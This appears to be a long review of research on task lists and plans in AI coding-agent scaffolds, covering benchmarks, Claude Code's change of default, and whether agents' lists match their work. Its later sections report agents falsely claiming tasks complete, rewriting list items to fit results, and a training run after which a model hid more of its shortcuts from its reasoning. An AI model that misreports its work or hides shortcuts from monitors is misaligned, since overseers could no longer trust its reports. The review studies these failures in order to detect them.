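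The increase in token use is much clearer, occurring on all 20 easy problems and on 18 of the 20 hard ones, where the average rose from about 209,000 to 295,000 tokens. CP-Agent never shortens its history, so the model could already see everything it had done, and the list gave it little new information. Szeider now leaves the tool off by default.

### Small gains on large programming jobs

Task lists are more likely to be useful on long jobs than on short puzzles. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on ProgramBench, a set of 200 jobs in which an agent rebuilds a whole program from scratch. The agent can run the original program to see how it behaves, and a good copy may need tens of thousands of lines of code.

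The researchers started with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold in which the model works through the command line, and added one component at a time. Their task list could hold up to ten items, and the scaffold inserted a reminder if the model hadn't updated the list for several rounds. They used two fairly strong models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The list improved both models' scores slightly, but other components helped more. Tools for reading, writing and finding files added 4.57 points for Qwen and 3.54 for DeepSeek, and subagents designed for this kind of job added 5.91 and 4.46.

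With the list, Qwen took only 1.9 percent fewer steps on average, but it used 21.1 percent more input tokens and wrote 40 percent more text. DeepSeek took only 1.1 percent fewer steps and used 3.5 percent more input tokens. The stronger models, by contrast, made savings on SWE-bench Verified.

The type of work may explain the difference. In a bug fix, further checking often becomes wasteful at some point, and a completed list can help the agent stop there. An agent rebuilding a program from scratch nearly always has more behaviour left to copy. In one of the better runs that Hu and colleagues describe, the agent's program still failed about a quarter of its tests, so stopping earlier would have saved money only by leaving work undone.

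### StateHarness and larger project records

A coding agent may need to remember the follow-up work its changes create, as well as its list of steps. If it changes the request handler while adding a rate limiter, it also has to update any code, tests and documentation that depend on the old version. In *StateHarness*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system to track such work and added it to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.

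The agent keeps a one-line statement of its current problem, a log of its findings and decisions, notes on how files are related, and a record of procedures that have repeatedly failed. The scaffold turns these into a short brief for the model. It asks for updates after every three tests and at intervals as the agent edits files. If the agent changes a function's inputs or deletes a file, the scaffold searches for other places the change might affect. If the agent seems stuck, for example after reading the same file three times, a separate model session can look through the log for something the agent has missed.

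| Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---:|---:|
| RefactorBench: complete chains of tasks | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench: follow-up checks passed | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench: mean reward on five tasks | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: regressions | 16 | 23 |
| ChainSWE: average recorded tokens | 24,900 | 35,300 |
| ChainSWE: average time | 300 seconds | 383 seconds |

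RefactorBench tests whether an agent can reorganise code without leaving parts of the project out of date. ChainSWE gives the agent a series of related bugs in one project. A regression is a test that passed before the agent's changes and failed afterwards.

Some of these gains rest on very few cases. The percentages for complete chains match 5 and 6 successes out of 17, so the difference may be a single chain. The token counts also don't fully include the separate diagnostic sessions.

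The increase in regressions is surprising, since StateHarness instructs the agent to rerun relevant tests before it finishes. This worked in one ChainSWE example, where both versions of the agent found the cause of a bug in a database library and made a broad change that fixed it. The ordinary agent stopped when the tests for that bug passed, although it had broken ten other tests. With StateHarness, the agent reran more tests, found a failure, and replaced its change with a narrower one that broke nothing. Across the benchmark, though, the agent fixed more bugs but also broke more tests with StateHarness than without it. Zou and colleagues don't identify the cause of the additional regressions.

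Zou and colleagues switched on the records, reminders, searches and diagnostic sessions together and never removed them one at a time, so their results don't show how much a task list alone would help. The gain in follow-up checks came from imports and documentation, which the search for affected files is designed to find. An agent with an ordinary task list would have to think of those places itself.

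Two of their examples show that recording unfinished work didn't always lead the agent to finish it. In one, the agent had to write tests that covered at least 90 percent of the branches (alternative paths) in its code. It reached 85.9 percent, recorded the shortfall, and continued until it reached 98.6 percent. In the other, it recorded that its data compression program had missed its targets and might need more adjustment, but stopped anyway.

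More management of this kind isn't always better. Zou and colleagues also tested LongHorizon-Harness, in which a manager assigns work to fresh sessions and an auditor checks their progress. It beat ordinary Claude Code on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, but on ChainSWE it fixed only 32.5 percent of the bugs, caused 47 regressions, and took more than seven times as long.

### Model strength, task length and context pressure

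The results from Fan and colleagues fit well with the idea that weaker models need a list and stronger ones don't, which would explain these mixed results. An experiment in *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) points the other way. It tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a model's prompt, including tool descriptions and an instruction to plan before each action. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model much smaller than any in the Nemotron tests, the planning instruction lowered scores on average.

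On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, planning lowered the score by an average of 0.029 across all combinations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to tools raised it by 0.177. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, planning lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Liu also tested eight of the combinations on HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5, and planning made no clear difference.

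Liu's agents had only four steps and no list to update. An agent with four steps gains little from being told to persist, and a small model may struggle to follow several instructions at once. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about adding planning prompts to short tasks, but it provides little evidence about using a list in a run of 40 turns.

How an agent's runs end without a list is probably a better guide to whether a list will help than the size of the model. If the agent often stops before trying a fix, as the 30B Nemotron model did, a list may keep it working. If it fixes the bug and then spends 30 turns checking the same code, a list may save money. If it already works for about the right length of time, a list adds tokens and may lead it to stop too early. This explanation fits most of the results above, but nobody has tested it by predicting which agents a list would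 help. A developer could look for these patterns in a few dozen trajectories before deciding whether to add a list.

Lists are more likely to help on longer tasks. *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps using a task summary, a progress tracker and a check on whether its last action worked. On the long tasks in MobileWorld, removing any one of these lowered success by 5 to 7 points. On AndroidWorld, where tasks are shorter and use a single app, the full version hurt performance, and the agent did better without the check on its last action. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), plans written in advance also helped mostly on complex tasks, although the agents didn't maintain a list.

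The list helped only a little on ProgramBench, even though runs averaged more than 100 steps, so length alone isn't enough to make a list very useful. The type of task also affects which models benefit from a scaffold as a whole. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full coding agent with many more components. On a benchmark of bug fixes, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. A strong model may need less help with familiar kinds of bug fixes but make better use of a scaffold on a large, open-ended job.

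The least tested explanation is context pressure, meaning how much of its history an agent loses because the context window is too small. CP-Agent lost none of its history. Hu and colleagues tested a list and context compression separately. Compression lowered Qwen's score by 4.86 points and DeepSeek's by 3.85, apparently because the agents lost details they still needed, but they didn't test whether adding only a list would recover some of those points. Zou and colleagues gave the agent each ChainSWE series in one continuous session, so they didn't test whether saved records help a new session resume the work.

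Fan and colleagues varied the context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens but removed the list only at the largest size. When the context was not shortened, 78.7 percent of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7 percent overflowed the largest. Fan and colleagues therefore tested the list where agents had the least need for external memory.

Running the same agents with and without a list, in context windows of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, would help show why lists work. If a list serves mainly as memory, it should help more in the smaller window. If it mainly prompts the agent to continue, the benefit should be similar in both, and a short reminder might be as effective while using fewer tokens.

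## Why some coding agents dropped the built-in list

The experiments that isolate the effect of a task list used models much weaker than the strongest current ones. Anthropic has nevertheless decided that its own strongest models don't need a task list. Since August 2026, Claude Code has given those models list tools only if the user opts in. OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in September, and the programmer Mario Zechner chose not to build a list into the coding agent Pi.

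### How Claude Code's default changed

According to Anthropic's changelog, these were the main steps:

| Date | Change in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| April 30, 2025 | The model gets a to-do list to help it stay on track |
| January 22, 2026 | Tasks arrive, with links between dependent items |
| January 23, 2026 | A setting lets users keep the old list temporarily |
| August 14, 2026 | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models lose the list tools |
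| September 10, 2026 | Only named older models keep the tools |

Programs built on Claude Code seem to have switched to Tasks later than terminal users did. According to *Claude Code Digest* (2026), the new tools replaced TodoWrite in version 2.1.142, which Anthropic released in the week of May 11. Developers then had to rewrite any monitoring script that expected a single list. Three months later, the rewritten scripts had nothing to read when the agent ran on a newer model.

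*Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (Ishikawa, 2026) identifies the August release as version 2.1.233 and lists the removal as its only breaking change, meaning one that can stop an existing setup from working. The models stayed the same. Opus 4.8 had been in Claude Code since late May, so it had the list tools for about 11 weeks before they were removed.

The August release removed the task-list tools from a named set of models. In September, Anthropic changed the default so that only Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models keep them. Any other model starts without a list, including one whose name Claude Code doesn't recognise.

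Users can bring the tools back by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TODO_TOOLS=1`. Developers who use the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building programs on Claude Code, can instead name one of the tools in the `allowedTools` option. The `tools` option also works, but it restricts the agent to the built-in tools named there, so naming only the list tools would remove the agent's tools for reading and editing files.

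### Anthropic's reasons

The only reason Anthropic gives in its documentation for leaving the list off by default is that newer models keep track of multi-step work without one. It cites no measurements to support this. It advises developers to opt in only if their application reads the list calls, either to log the agent's activity or to display progress. For these models, Anthropic therefore treats the list as information for people and other programs, and no longer as an aid to the model.

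In *Seeing like an agent*, Claude Code engineer Thariq Shihipar described how the list became a problem. Anthropic published the post on April 10, 2026, according to Moen's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Code Tool Design Philosophy Behind AI Agent Development* (2026). An earlier version was already circulating in February, when gu-log's *How the Claude Code Team Designs Tools* (2026) discussed it.

The regular reminders made later models reluctant to change the list. Sharing the list was also a problem. Shihipar recalls in *Anthropic 官方指南*, a Chinese translation of the post, that Opus 4.5 was better at using subagents, which raised the question of how several of them could share one to-do list, a problem that Tasks addressed.

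Shihipar concludes from this that a tool one model needs can limit a later one, so developers should keep checking whether each tool is still necessary. Claude Code had about 20 tools at the time, and the team was slow to add more because each one gives the model another option to consider. Shihipar also recommends supporting only a few models of similar ability, since a tool that suits one may hold back another.

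This account is good evidence against the reminders but weaker evidence against the list, because a scaffold can stop sending reminders and still let the model write lists. The post also came out four months before the August change, at a time when the team responded to a restrictive list by making a more flexible one.

*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), a conversation from July 2026, comes closer to explaining the August decision. In it, Shihipar says the team had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80 percent for Opus 4.8, Fable and future models, while older models still get the full prompt. The team had found that the full prompt over-constrained the newer models. Examples in the prompt, for instance, made them less creative. Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, describes an instruction to verify every change to a user interface, which made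 little sense when the user wanted a quick correction to some text.

Neither mentioned dropping the list, but the August default and the shorter prompt divide older models from newer ones at almost the same point. Wu said the team checks prompt changes against internal and external tests, so Anthropic may well have unpublished results for the list too.

OpenAI reports, in figures quoted by Willison, that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut costs by 33 to 67 percent in a sample of its internal coding tests. These prompts had fewer repeated instructions and examples and simpler tool descriptions. The result makes it plausible that removing the list tools and their instructions would help, but it doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, would come from removing the list.

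Wu's explanation of why Claude Code has a separate tool for editing files also applies to lists. A model can edit a file with an ordinary command, but a dedicated tool lets the scaffold recognise the edit and show it to the user for approval. For users who no longer approve each edit, Wu thought the team could probably remove the tool without harm.

### A fix for early stopping that became unnecessary

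Anthropic had already removed another part of a scaffold, the context reset, because a newer model didn't need it. The reset had given Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fresh start to counter its tendency to stop early near its context limit, a behaviour sometimes called "context anxiety".

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight" with Opus 4.5. An unnecessary reset forces the agent to reread its notes and code, and the agent loses anything the notes leave out. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says more generally that a scaffold contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve.

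Developers can test whether a model still needs resets more easily than whether it still needs a list. Resets had one purpose, and a developer can see whether a new model stops early without them. A list can serve as a memory, a reason to keep working and a display, so a model may stop needing it for one purpose and still benefit from it for another. A forgotten item is also harder to notice than a run that ends halfway. If the agent adds the limiter and its tests but forgets the documentation, the result can look finished.

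Anthropic's newer hosted service, Managed Agents, stores a log of every session event outside the context window. After a compaction, the scaffold can retrieve the original request or an earlier tool result from the log. The log protects against some of the same losses as a task list, but it doesn't directly record what remains to be done, so the agent has to find out by comparing the request with the completed work.

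### Zechner's objection and Pi

In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) argues from experience that to-do lists usually confuse models more than they help. A list adds state that the model must track and update, which creates more chances for mistakes. Suppose the agent has tested the limiter but not updated the list. Its context contains a successful test result and a list in which "Test it" is still pending, so it may run the tests again or reason about whether something is missing.

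Pi gives the model four tools, which read files, write files, edit files and run commands. The tool descriptions and system prompt together take up less than 1,000 tokens. Users who want a list can have the agent keep one in an ordinary file such as TODO.md, with a checkbox for each item. They can open and correct this file themselves at any time.

Keeping the list in a file doesn't remove the burden that Zechner objects to, because the model still has to update the checkboxes. But it makes the list optional, so when a job doesn't need one, the model's input contains no list tool, no instructions for using it and no reminders.

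Zechner also ran Pi with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts per task, and submitted the results to the public leaderboard. The other agents in the comparison, such as Codex, Cursor and Windsurf, ran with their native models. Unlike many of them, Pi had a short prompt and no subagents, plan mode or background commands. Because the benchmark tested the whole agent, the effect of omitting the list can't be determined from the score.

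The leaderboard offers some evidence that an agent can compete without a list tool. Zechner points to Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own agent, which gives the model only a terminal session and was competitive with agents that had far more elaborate tools. The model could still write a list to a file, so it may sometimes have used one.

Pi also had no compaction at the time, but Zechner could fit hundreds of exchanges into one session, so the model rarely needed a list to recover lost information. Developers whose sessions regularly overflow the context window have more reason to keep a list.

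### Planning without a list tool

Models can still plan without the list tools. Ishikawa reports that without them, Claude explains its plan in prose and then carries it out. Claude Code also still has a plan mode, in which the model works out an approach before it changes any code. On September 22, after the list tools had been removed, Anthropic added a command for this mode to the VS Code version of Claude Code.

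Ishikawa compared the two defaults on one task:

| | With list tools | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Turns | 7 | 5 |
| Output tokens | 2,286 | 1,373 |
| Cost | $0.405 | $0.323 |

Dropping the list saved about 20 percent by removing ten calls that had created and updated items. The two versions differed by only two turns, so the model must have sent many of those calls together. A single short task can't show how much overhead a list adds to a long job, where it might also prevent a mistake. Ishikawa doesn't compare the quality of the two results.

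Other parts of Claude Code now serve some of the list's purposes. Since May, the /goal command has addressed early stopping without a list. Larger context windows also let the agent keep more of its history. With Sonnet 5, Claude Code now compacts the conversation only after about 967,000 tokens. Window size can't fully explain the new default, though, because Sonnet 4.6 also has a million-token window and still gets the list tools.

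Keeping track of work is also a different ability from finishing it. Wu said in July that users dislike it when Claude reports that it has finished two of five parts and asks whether to continue. In that case, the model has kept track of the remaining work but stops anyway. Anthropic's stated reason for the new default covers only the ability to keep track.

Developers can test that reason because one setting turns the tools back on for the same model. They could give the agent requests with a dozen parts, some easy to overlook, and count how many parts it completes with and without the list. Some requests should be long enough to force a compaction, since a model without a written list is most likely to lose an item then.

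### Agents that still have a list

Claude Code is the clearest example of an agent that still supplies a list by default, which it does when it runs one of the older models. Anthropic's reasoning implies that these models still need help with tracking, and they still get the full system prompt. The experiment by Fan and colleagues gives some support for treating models differently, since only the weakest of their four models solved significantly more tasks with a list.

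OpenDev and Crush also have built-in list tools. When an OpenDev agent tries to stop, the scaffold uses the list to name any unfinished items, so removing the list would also mean replacing that check. Crush recommends its list only for larger jobs.

Supporting many different models is another reason for a scaffold to keep a list. Willison pointed out to Wu and Shihipar that relying on a model's judgment stops working when developers also want to use cheaper models for easier tasks. Anthropic avoids this problem by writing a different prompt for each model, but a small project may not have the resources for the testing this requires. Keeping the list for every model is simpler, even if the strongest ones gain little from it.

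Claude Code's default may be wrong for some of the weakest models. Developers can connect it to other companies' models, and it leaves out the list tools if it doesn't recognise a model's name. It can therefore treat a small open-weight model like Anthropic's newest ones, although the small model may be the kind that a list helps most.

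## Whether the list shows what the agent is doing

A list that exists mainly for people and other programs to read is useful only if it is accurate. Suppose the rate-limiting agent's list marks "Write the limiter" as completed and "Test it" as in progress. A developer could conclude that the agent intends to test the limiter, that it is doing so now, and that the limiter is finished. Any of these can be false while the other two are true. For example, the agent might be testing the limiter as it intended, although the limiter is unfinished and never refuses a request.

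Intentions are the hardest to check, because the only evidence of them is what the model writes and does. If the agent lists a test but never runs it, it may never have meant to, or it may have changed its plan after writing the list. Researchers have therefore mostly measured whether an agent's actions match its plan and whether it has finished the work it reports as complete.

### What a program can read from a list

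An agent without a list can still write "The limiter is in place, so I'll check it next." A person understands this, but a program would need another model to work out which item the sentence refers to and whether "in place" means finished. With a list tool, the agent gives the same update as a call with fixed fields, which a program can log without interpreting text.

A program can use the position of task-list updates in the trajectory to group the agent's other calls by item. If the agent marks "Write the limiter" in progress at tool call 6 and completed at call 19, the program can show a reviewer the 12 calls in between as the work on that item. It can also raise a warning if no file changed during those calls, or if an item has been active for 50 calls.

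A program can count items more reliably than a model can. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that kept its to-do items as separate files. It added four files to the existing six and reported that pending items had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent listed the directory, found ten files and corrected the total in its status file.

Nobody can check whether an agent followed its plan unless the plan is written down. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined agents in three settings but could judge adherence to a plan in only one. The agents in the other two settings, one of which was fixing bugs from SWE-bench, left no explicit plan in their records.

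### How closely agents follow a developer's plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing bugs. Its standard plan has four phases:

1. Navigate: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduce: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validate: run new tests on the patched code.

Developers wrote this plan, and the researchers wrote its variations. The plan was a fixed part of the system prompt, so the study is only indirect evidence about task lists, which agents write and update themselves.

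The four models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all well behind current models. They attempted 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro.

A program assigned each action to a phase. Reading a file counted as navigation, for example, and writing a new test before any edit counted as reproduction. Two people independently labelled a sample of 320 actions, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program's.

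Liu and colleagues then scored each trajectory on three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The number of planned phases that appear, divided by the number planned |
| Order | The largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number planned |
| Fidelity | The number of planned phases, divided by that number plus any other kinds of phase that appear |

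The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three measures, so high scores on two can't fully offset a low score on the third.

In one of their examples, the agent wrote a reproducing test at step 1, first read the code at step 5, edited it at step 8, and validated the change at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. In the planned order, the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. At most three of these numbers form a rising sequence (1, 8, 10), so the order score is 3/4. Now suppose the agent also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. That makes five kinds of phase, four of them planned, so fidelity is 4/5. The overall score is

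(1 × 0.75 × 0.8)^(1/3) ≈ 0.84

The score doesn't measure the quality of the work. A test that checks the wrong thing still counts as reproduction, and the agent in this example failed to fix the bug.

For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the standard plan more closely than failed ones. The other two models showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its failed runs were, if anything, slightly more compliant than its successful ones. A monitoring program that treated every departure from the plan as a problem would have flagged many of GPT-5 mini's quick, correct fixes.

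### Removing, repeating and changing the plan

Liu and colleagues tested the standard plan and seven alternatives:

| Setting | Effect on the number of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Baseline |
| No plan | Fell for all four models, most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Without reproduction | Fell for all four models, most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Without validation | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
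| Existing tests added at the start and end | Fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more for the DeepSeek models |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching before reproduction | Fell moderately for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small; no real change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rose for all four models |

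Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still worked in much the same way and fixed only slightly fewer bugs. The DeepSeek models tended to read some code, patch it and stop. Their results dropped the most, even though they had followed the plan less closely than Devstral-small.

Repeating the plan kept agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders. But it made only DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely, so the other models must have benefited in a way the compliance score doesn't measure. Claude Code's developers had found that regular reminders made newer models reluctant to revise their lists. The two findings are compatible because the plan repeated in the study was never meant to change.

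The plan also did some harm. Each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without a plan that it failed to fix with one, and between 4 and 16 of these remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for chance variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the agent with the plan had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing the code to pass it.

Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the plan left out reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug less consistently than when they had no plan, apparently because they took the omission as a sign to skip that step. GPT-5 mini relied on validation to find and repair its incorrect patches, and without that phase it submitted them too early.

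DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate this effect. With reproduction removed from the plan, it produced incorrectly formatted tool calls in 349 tasks, and the repeated errors ended the runs. The same problem occurred in 413 tasks when the only change was a request for a summary at the end, so these failures reflect the model's fragility in this scaffold more than the quality of the plans.

If the finding carries over to lists that agents write, an agent that leaves "Test it" off its list may be less likely to test its work than an agent without a list. Liu and colleagues didn't study this, and an agent with a list tool can add the missing item later.

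The study also found that agents often went through the standard phases without being asked to, so a match between a plan and an agent's actions doesn't show that the agent was using the plan. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first, and anyone who relied on the plan would have been wrong about what it was doing.

### Plans that agents write themselves

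*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing task lists, because the models wrote the plans. Before acting, the model chose a type of plan: a fixed sequence, a sequence to revise along the way, a nested plan, or several alternatives. It then wrote the plan and worked through an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its input. The researchers ran three open-weight models three times each.

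A program matched the steps of the plan to the agent's actions. It allowed extra actions between steps, but every step it could score had to appear in the planned order. One plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent checked two countertops before taking the mug and then did the rest in order, so it had followed the plan.

These are the percentages of runs that followed the whole plan:

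| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent, which leaves out Gemma's much lower result on SWE-bench. The rates were higher on WebArena, another set of website tasks, but the paper's text and table give different figures for it.

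Longer plans were much harder to follow. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek followed 39 percent of its plans with four or five steps, 10 percent of those with eight to ten, and 6 percent of longer ones. Much of this decline is what one would expect from such a strict test. If an agent had an 80 percent chance of carrying out each step in order, independently of the others, it would follow a five-step plan 33 percent of the time and a ten-step plan 11 percent of the time:

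0.8^5 ≈ 0.33 and 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

So an agent could have a low rate and still carry out most of its steps. The rates also count sensible changes of plan together with mistakes, because the ordinary loop had no procedure for updating the plan. An agent with a list tool could revise its list when it learned something new, which would make the list match its actions better. These results are a good reason not to rely on an agent's first plan to predict what it will do, but they don't show how accurate a regularly updated list is.

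Oota and colleagues also built scaffolds that gave the model the steps in the planned order instead of letting it choose the order. On ALFWorld, running a nested plan this way raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48 to 84 percent. The order of work then matched the plan by design, so a developer could rely on it. But the agents often used up their allowed steps before finishing, and completed the full nested plan in only 30 to 41 percent of tasks.

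Agents using the revisable sequence completed every step in every ALFWorld task but achieved the goal in only 55 to 66 percent of them. Completing every step was therefore weak evidence of success. The completion rate may also be inflated, because the scaffold let the model revise the remaining steps as it went, and steps it dropped may not have counted as unfinished.

How good a plan looked was also a poor predictor of success. When another model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, the correlation between a plan's grade and the outcome was at most 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. A developer who approves an agent's list because it looks sensible therefore learns very little about whether the agent will succeed.

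### How well a language model can judge adherence

Fixed rules can match actions to the plan in a simulated kitchen, where "take mug" has one meaning, but most coding work is too varied for them. A language model can instead read the plan and the trajectory and judge whether they agree.

Jia and colleagues organised such judgments in their Goal-Plan-Action framework. It treats failures as mismatches between what the user wants, what the agent plans and what it does, and has a separate model judge for each of seven questions:

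| Judge | Question |
|---|---|
| Goal fulfilment | Did the result satisfy the user's goal? |
| Plan quality | Was the plan a good way to reach the goal? |
| Tool selection | Did the plan use the right tool for each step? |
| Plan adherence | Did the actions follow the plan? |
| Tool calling | Were the tool calls valid, and did the agent read the results correctly? |
| Logical consistency | Did each step follow from earlier information, and did the agent finish its own to-do items? |
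| Execution efficiency | Did the agent avoid unnecessary work? |

Whether an agent completes a task doesn't show whether it followed its plan. It can ignore a poor plan and succeed, or follow a plan exactly and fail because the plan doesn't solve the problem.

The main test used records of research agents answering questions from GAIA, in which human experts had marked 281 errors. The judges, all based on Claude Sonnet 4, each had a narrow question and together caught 95 percent of the errors. A single judge that looked for every kind of error at once caught 55 percent.

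The adherence judge caught 89 percent of the errors that people had classified as departures from the plan, but only 52 percent of its flags matched such an error. The test contained 65 of these errors, so the judge caught about 58, missed about 7 and raised about 53 unmatched flags. Jia and colleagues found that the human annotations were incomplete, so some of the unmatched flags were probably real problems. Even so, a scaffold that stopped the agent at every flag would interrupt it too often. The judge is better suited to pointing a human reviewer to suspicious steps.

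The adherence judge agreed with a person 86 percent of the time when Jia and colleagues had it grade whole runs on a three-level scale. It also gave similar scores when it judged the same run repeatedly. This consistency doesn't show that the scores are right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

People also sometimes disagree about whether an agent kept to its plan. Oota and colleagues had two annotators judge this for 100 ALFWorld runs, and the two agreed on 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The rule-based program agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. In Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, people agreed almost perfectly on whether an action was navigation, reproduction, patching or validation.

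The tasks aren't directly comparable, since labelling one action is easier than judging a whole run. But the contrast suggests that the wording of a list limits how well anyone can check whether an agent followed it. If two careful readers interpret a plan differently, a stronger judge won't settle whether the agent followed it.

### Where the list and the work differ

A list with vague items reveals little about what the agent is doing. Almost any edit could count as work on "Improve the limiter", so neither a person nor a model can tell when the agent has strayed from it. "Refuse the 101st request in a minute" is much easier to check, but the agent may not know enough to write such an item until it has read the code.

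A list also leaves out actions that don't belong to any item. Liu and colleagues' agents often ran existing tests that the plan didn't mention, which was useful. But an agent could also change a password file or delete a folder while "Write the limiter" was in progress, and the list would look the same. Someone who needs to know everything the agent did has to examine its tool calls.

The timing of updates also matters. Suppose the agent finds the request handler by call 5, then writes the limiter, the tests and the documentation over the next 35 calls without updating its list. At call 41, it marks all these items completed. The final list is correct, but for most of the run it was wrong about the current work. A program can detect that several items went from pending to completed at once, but it can't tell from the list which calls belonged to which item.

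An agent can also rewrite an item to fit what it has done, for example changing "Limit requests for each user" to "Add a basic request limit". A developer could see this change in saved versions of the list, but could not tell from them whether the agent had learned that the original item was unnecessary or had lowered its target to match the result.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Task lists are different from reasoning, but developers who penalise agents for lists that reveal problems might similarly get lists that show fewer problems without any improvement in the work.

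### Linking an item to file changes and test results

False completion reports are common, and a more detailed review by the same agent doesn't necessarily correct them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, includes a case where a user asked an agent to recheck a feature item by item. The agent reported that all ten tasks were in place and the whole feature worked. The user then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column to store it.

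A list can also make a later agent overconfident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed a job after a failed attempt, with a nearly completed task list and a project folder that had no unsaved changes. The list and the folder were consistent, but both came from the failed attempt, so neither was independent evidence for the other. The paper proposes comparing the project's starting and ending revisions, inspecting the changed lines, and running the relevant tests in the same workspace.

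A scaffold could do this for every item. Claude Code can run a script when the agent creates an item and when it tries to complete one, as Anthropic documents, and Mintlify lists the item's ID, subject and description among the data that the script receives. A further script could save the current Git commit whenever an item becomes active. The stored record for the limiter might then be:

```
item:           2  "Write the limiter"
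started at:     commit a41f
completed at:   commit c90e
files changed:  server.py, limiter.py
test command:   pytest tests/test_limiter.py
test result:    passed at commit c90e
```

A program can use this record to reject the completion if no relevant file changed, if the test failed, or if the test ran on an older commit than the one the agent is reporting on. Yang and colleagues found a case of the last error. An agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to the previous version, and the new one hadn't started yet.

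The record should also include where the result was supposed to go. In another of their cases, an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported that it was done. But it had pushed to the main repository, while the user's pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. The agent had actually run the tests and pushed the code, and only a check of the pull request itself would have found the mistake.

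An item such as "Find the request handler" may not change any file. The program could instead store the file's name and the call that opened it, which would show that the agent looked at the file but not that it chose the right one. When several agents are working, giving each its own working copy keeps their edits separate in the record, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that a controlling program once gave several such agents the wrong starting revision.

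A test linked to an item may still not cover it. Yang and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to create the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported all tasks complete, but the code stopped before restoring the indexes of tables that already had the new type of key, a case neither test covered. An evidence record would at least let a reviewer see which tests the agent had relied on.

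A model can examine the evidence in more depth. Armadillo's *claude code hooks* describes a type of hook that starts another agent, which can read files and test output for up to 50 turns before it allows or blocks completion. The hook's default time limit is 60 seconds, so a developer with a slow test suite would have to raise it.

The detector that Yang and colleagues built to check reports against the record found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. It was sometimes too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a particular file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim, since the file had been missing before and the command normally creates it. A scaffold that required direct proof of every such detail would leave many finished items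 open.
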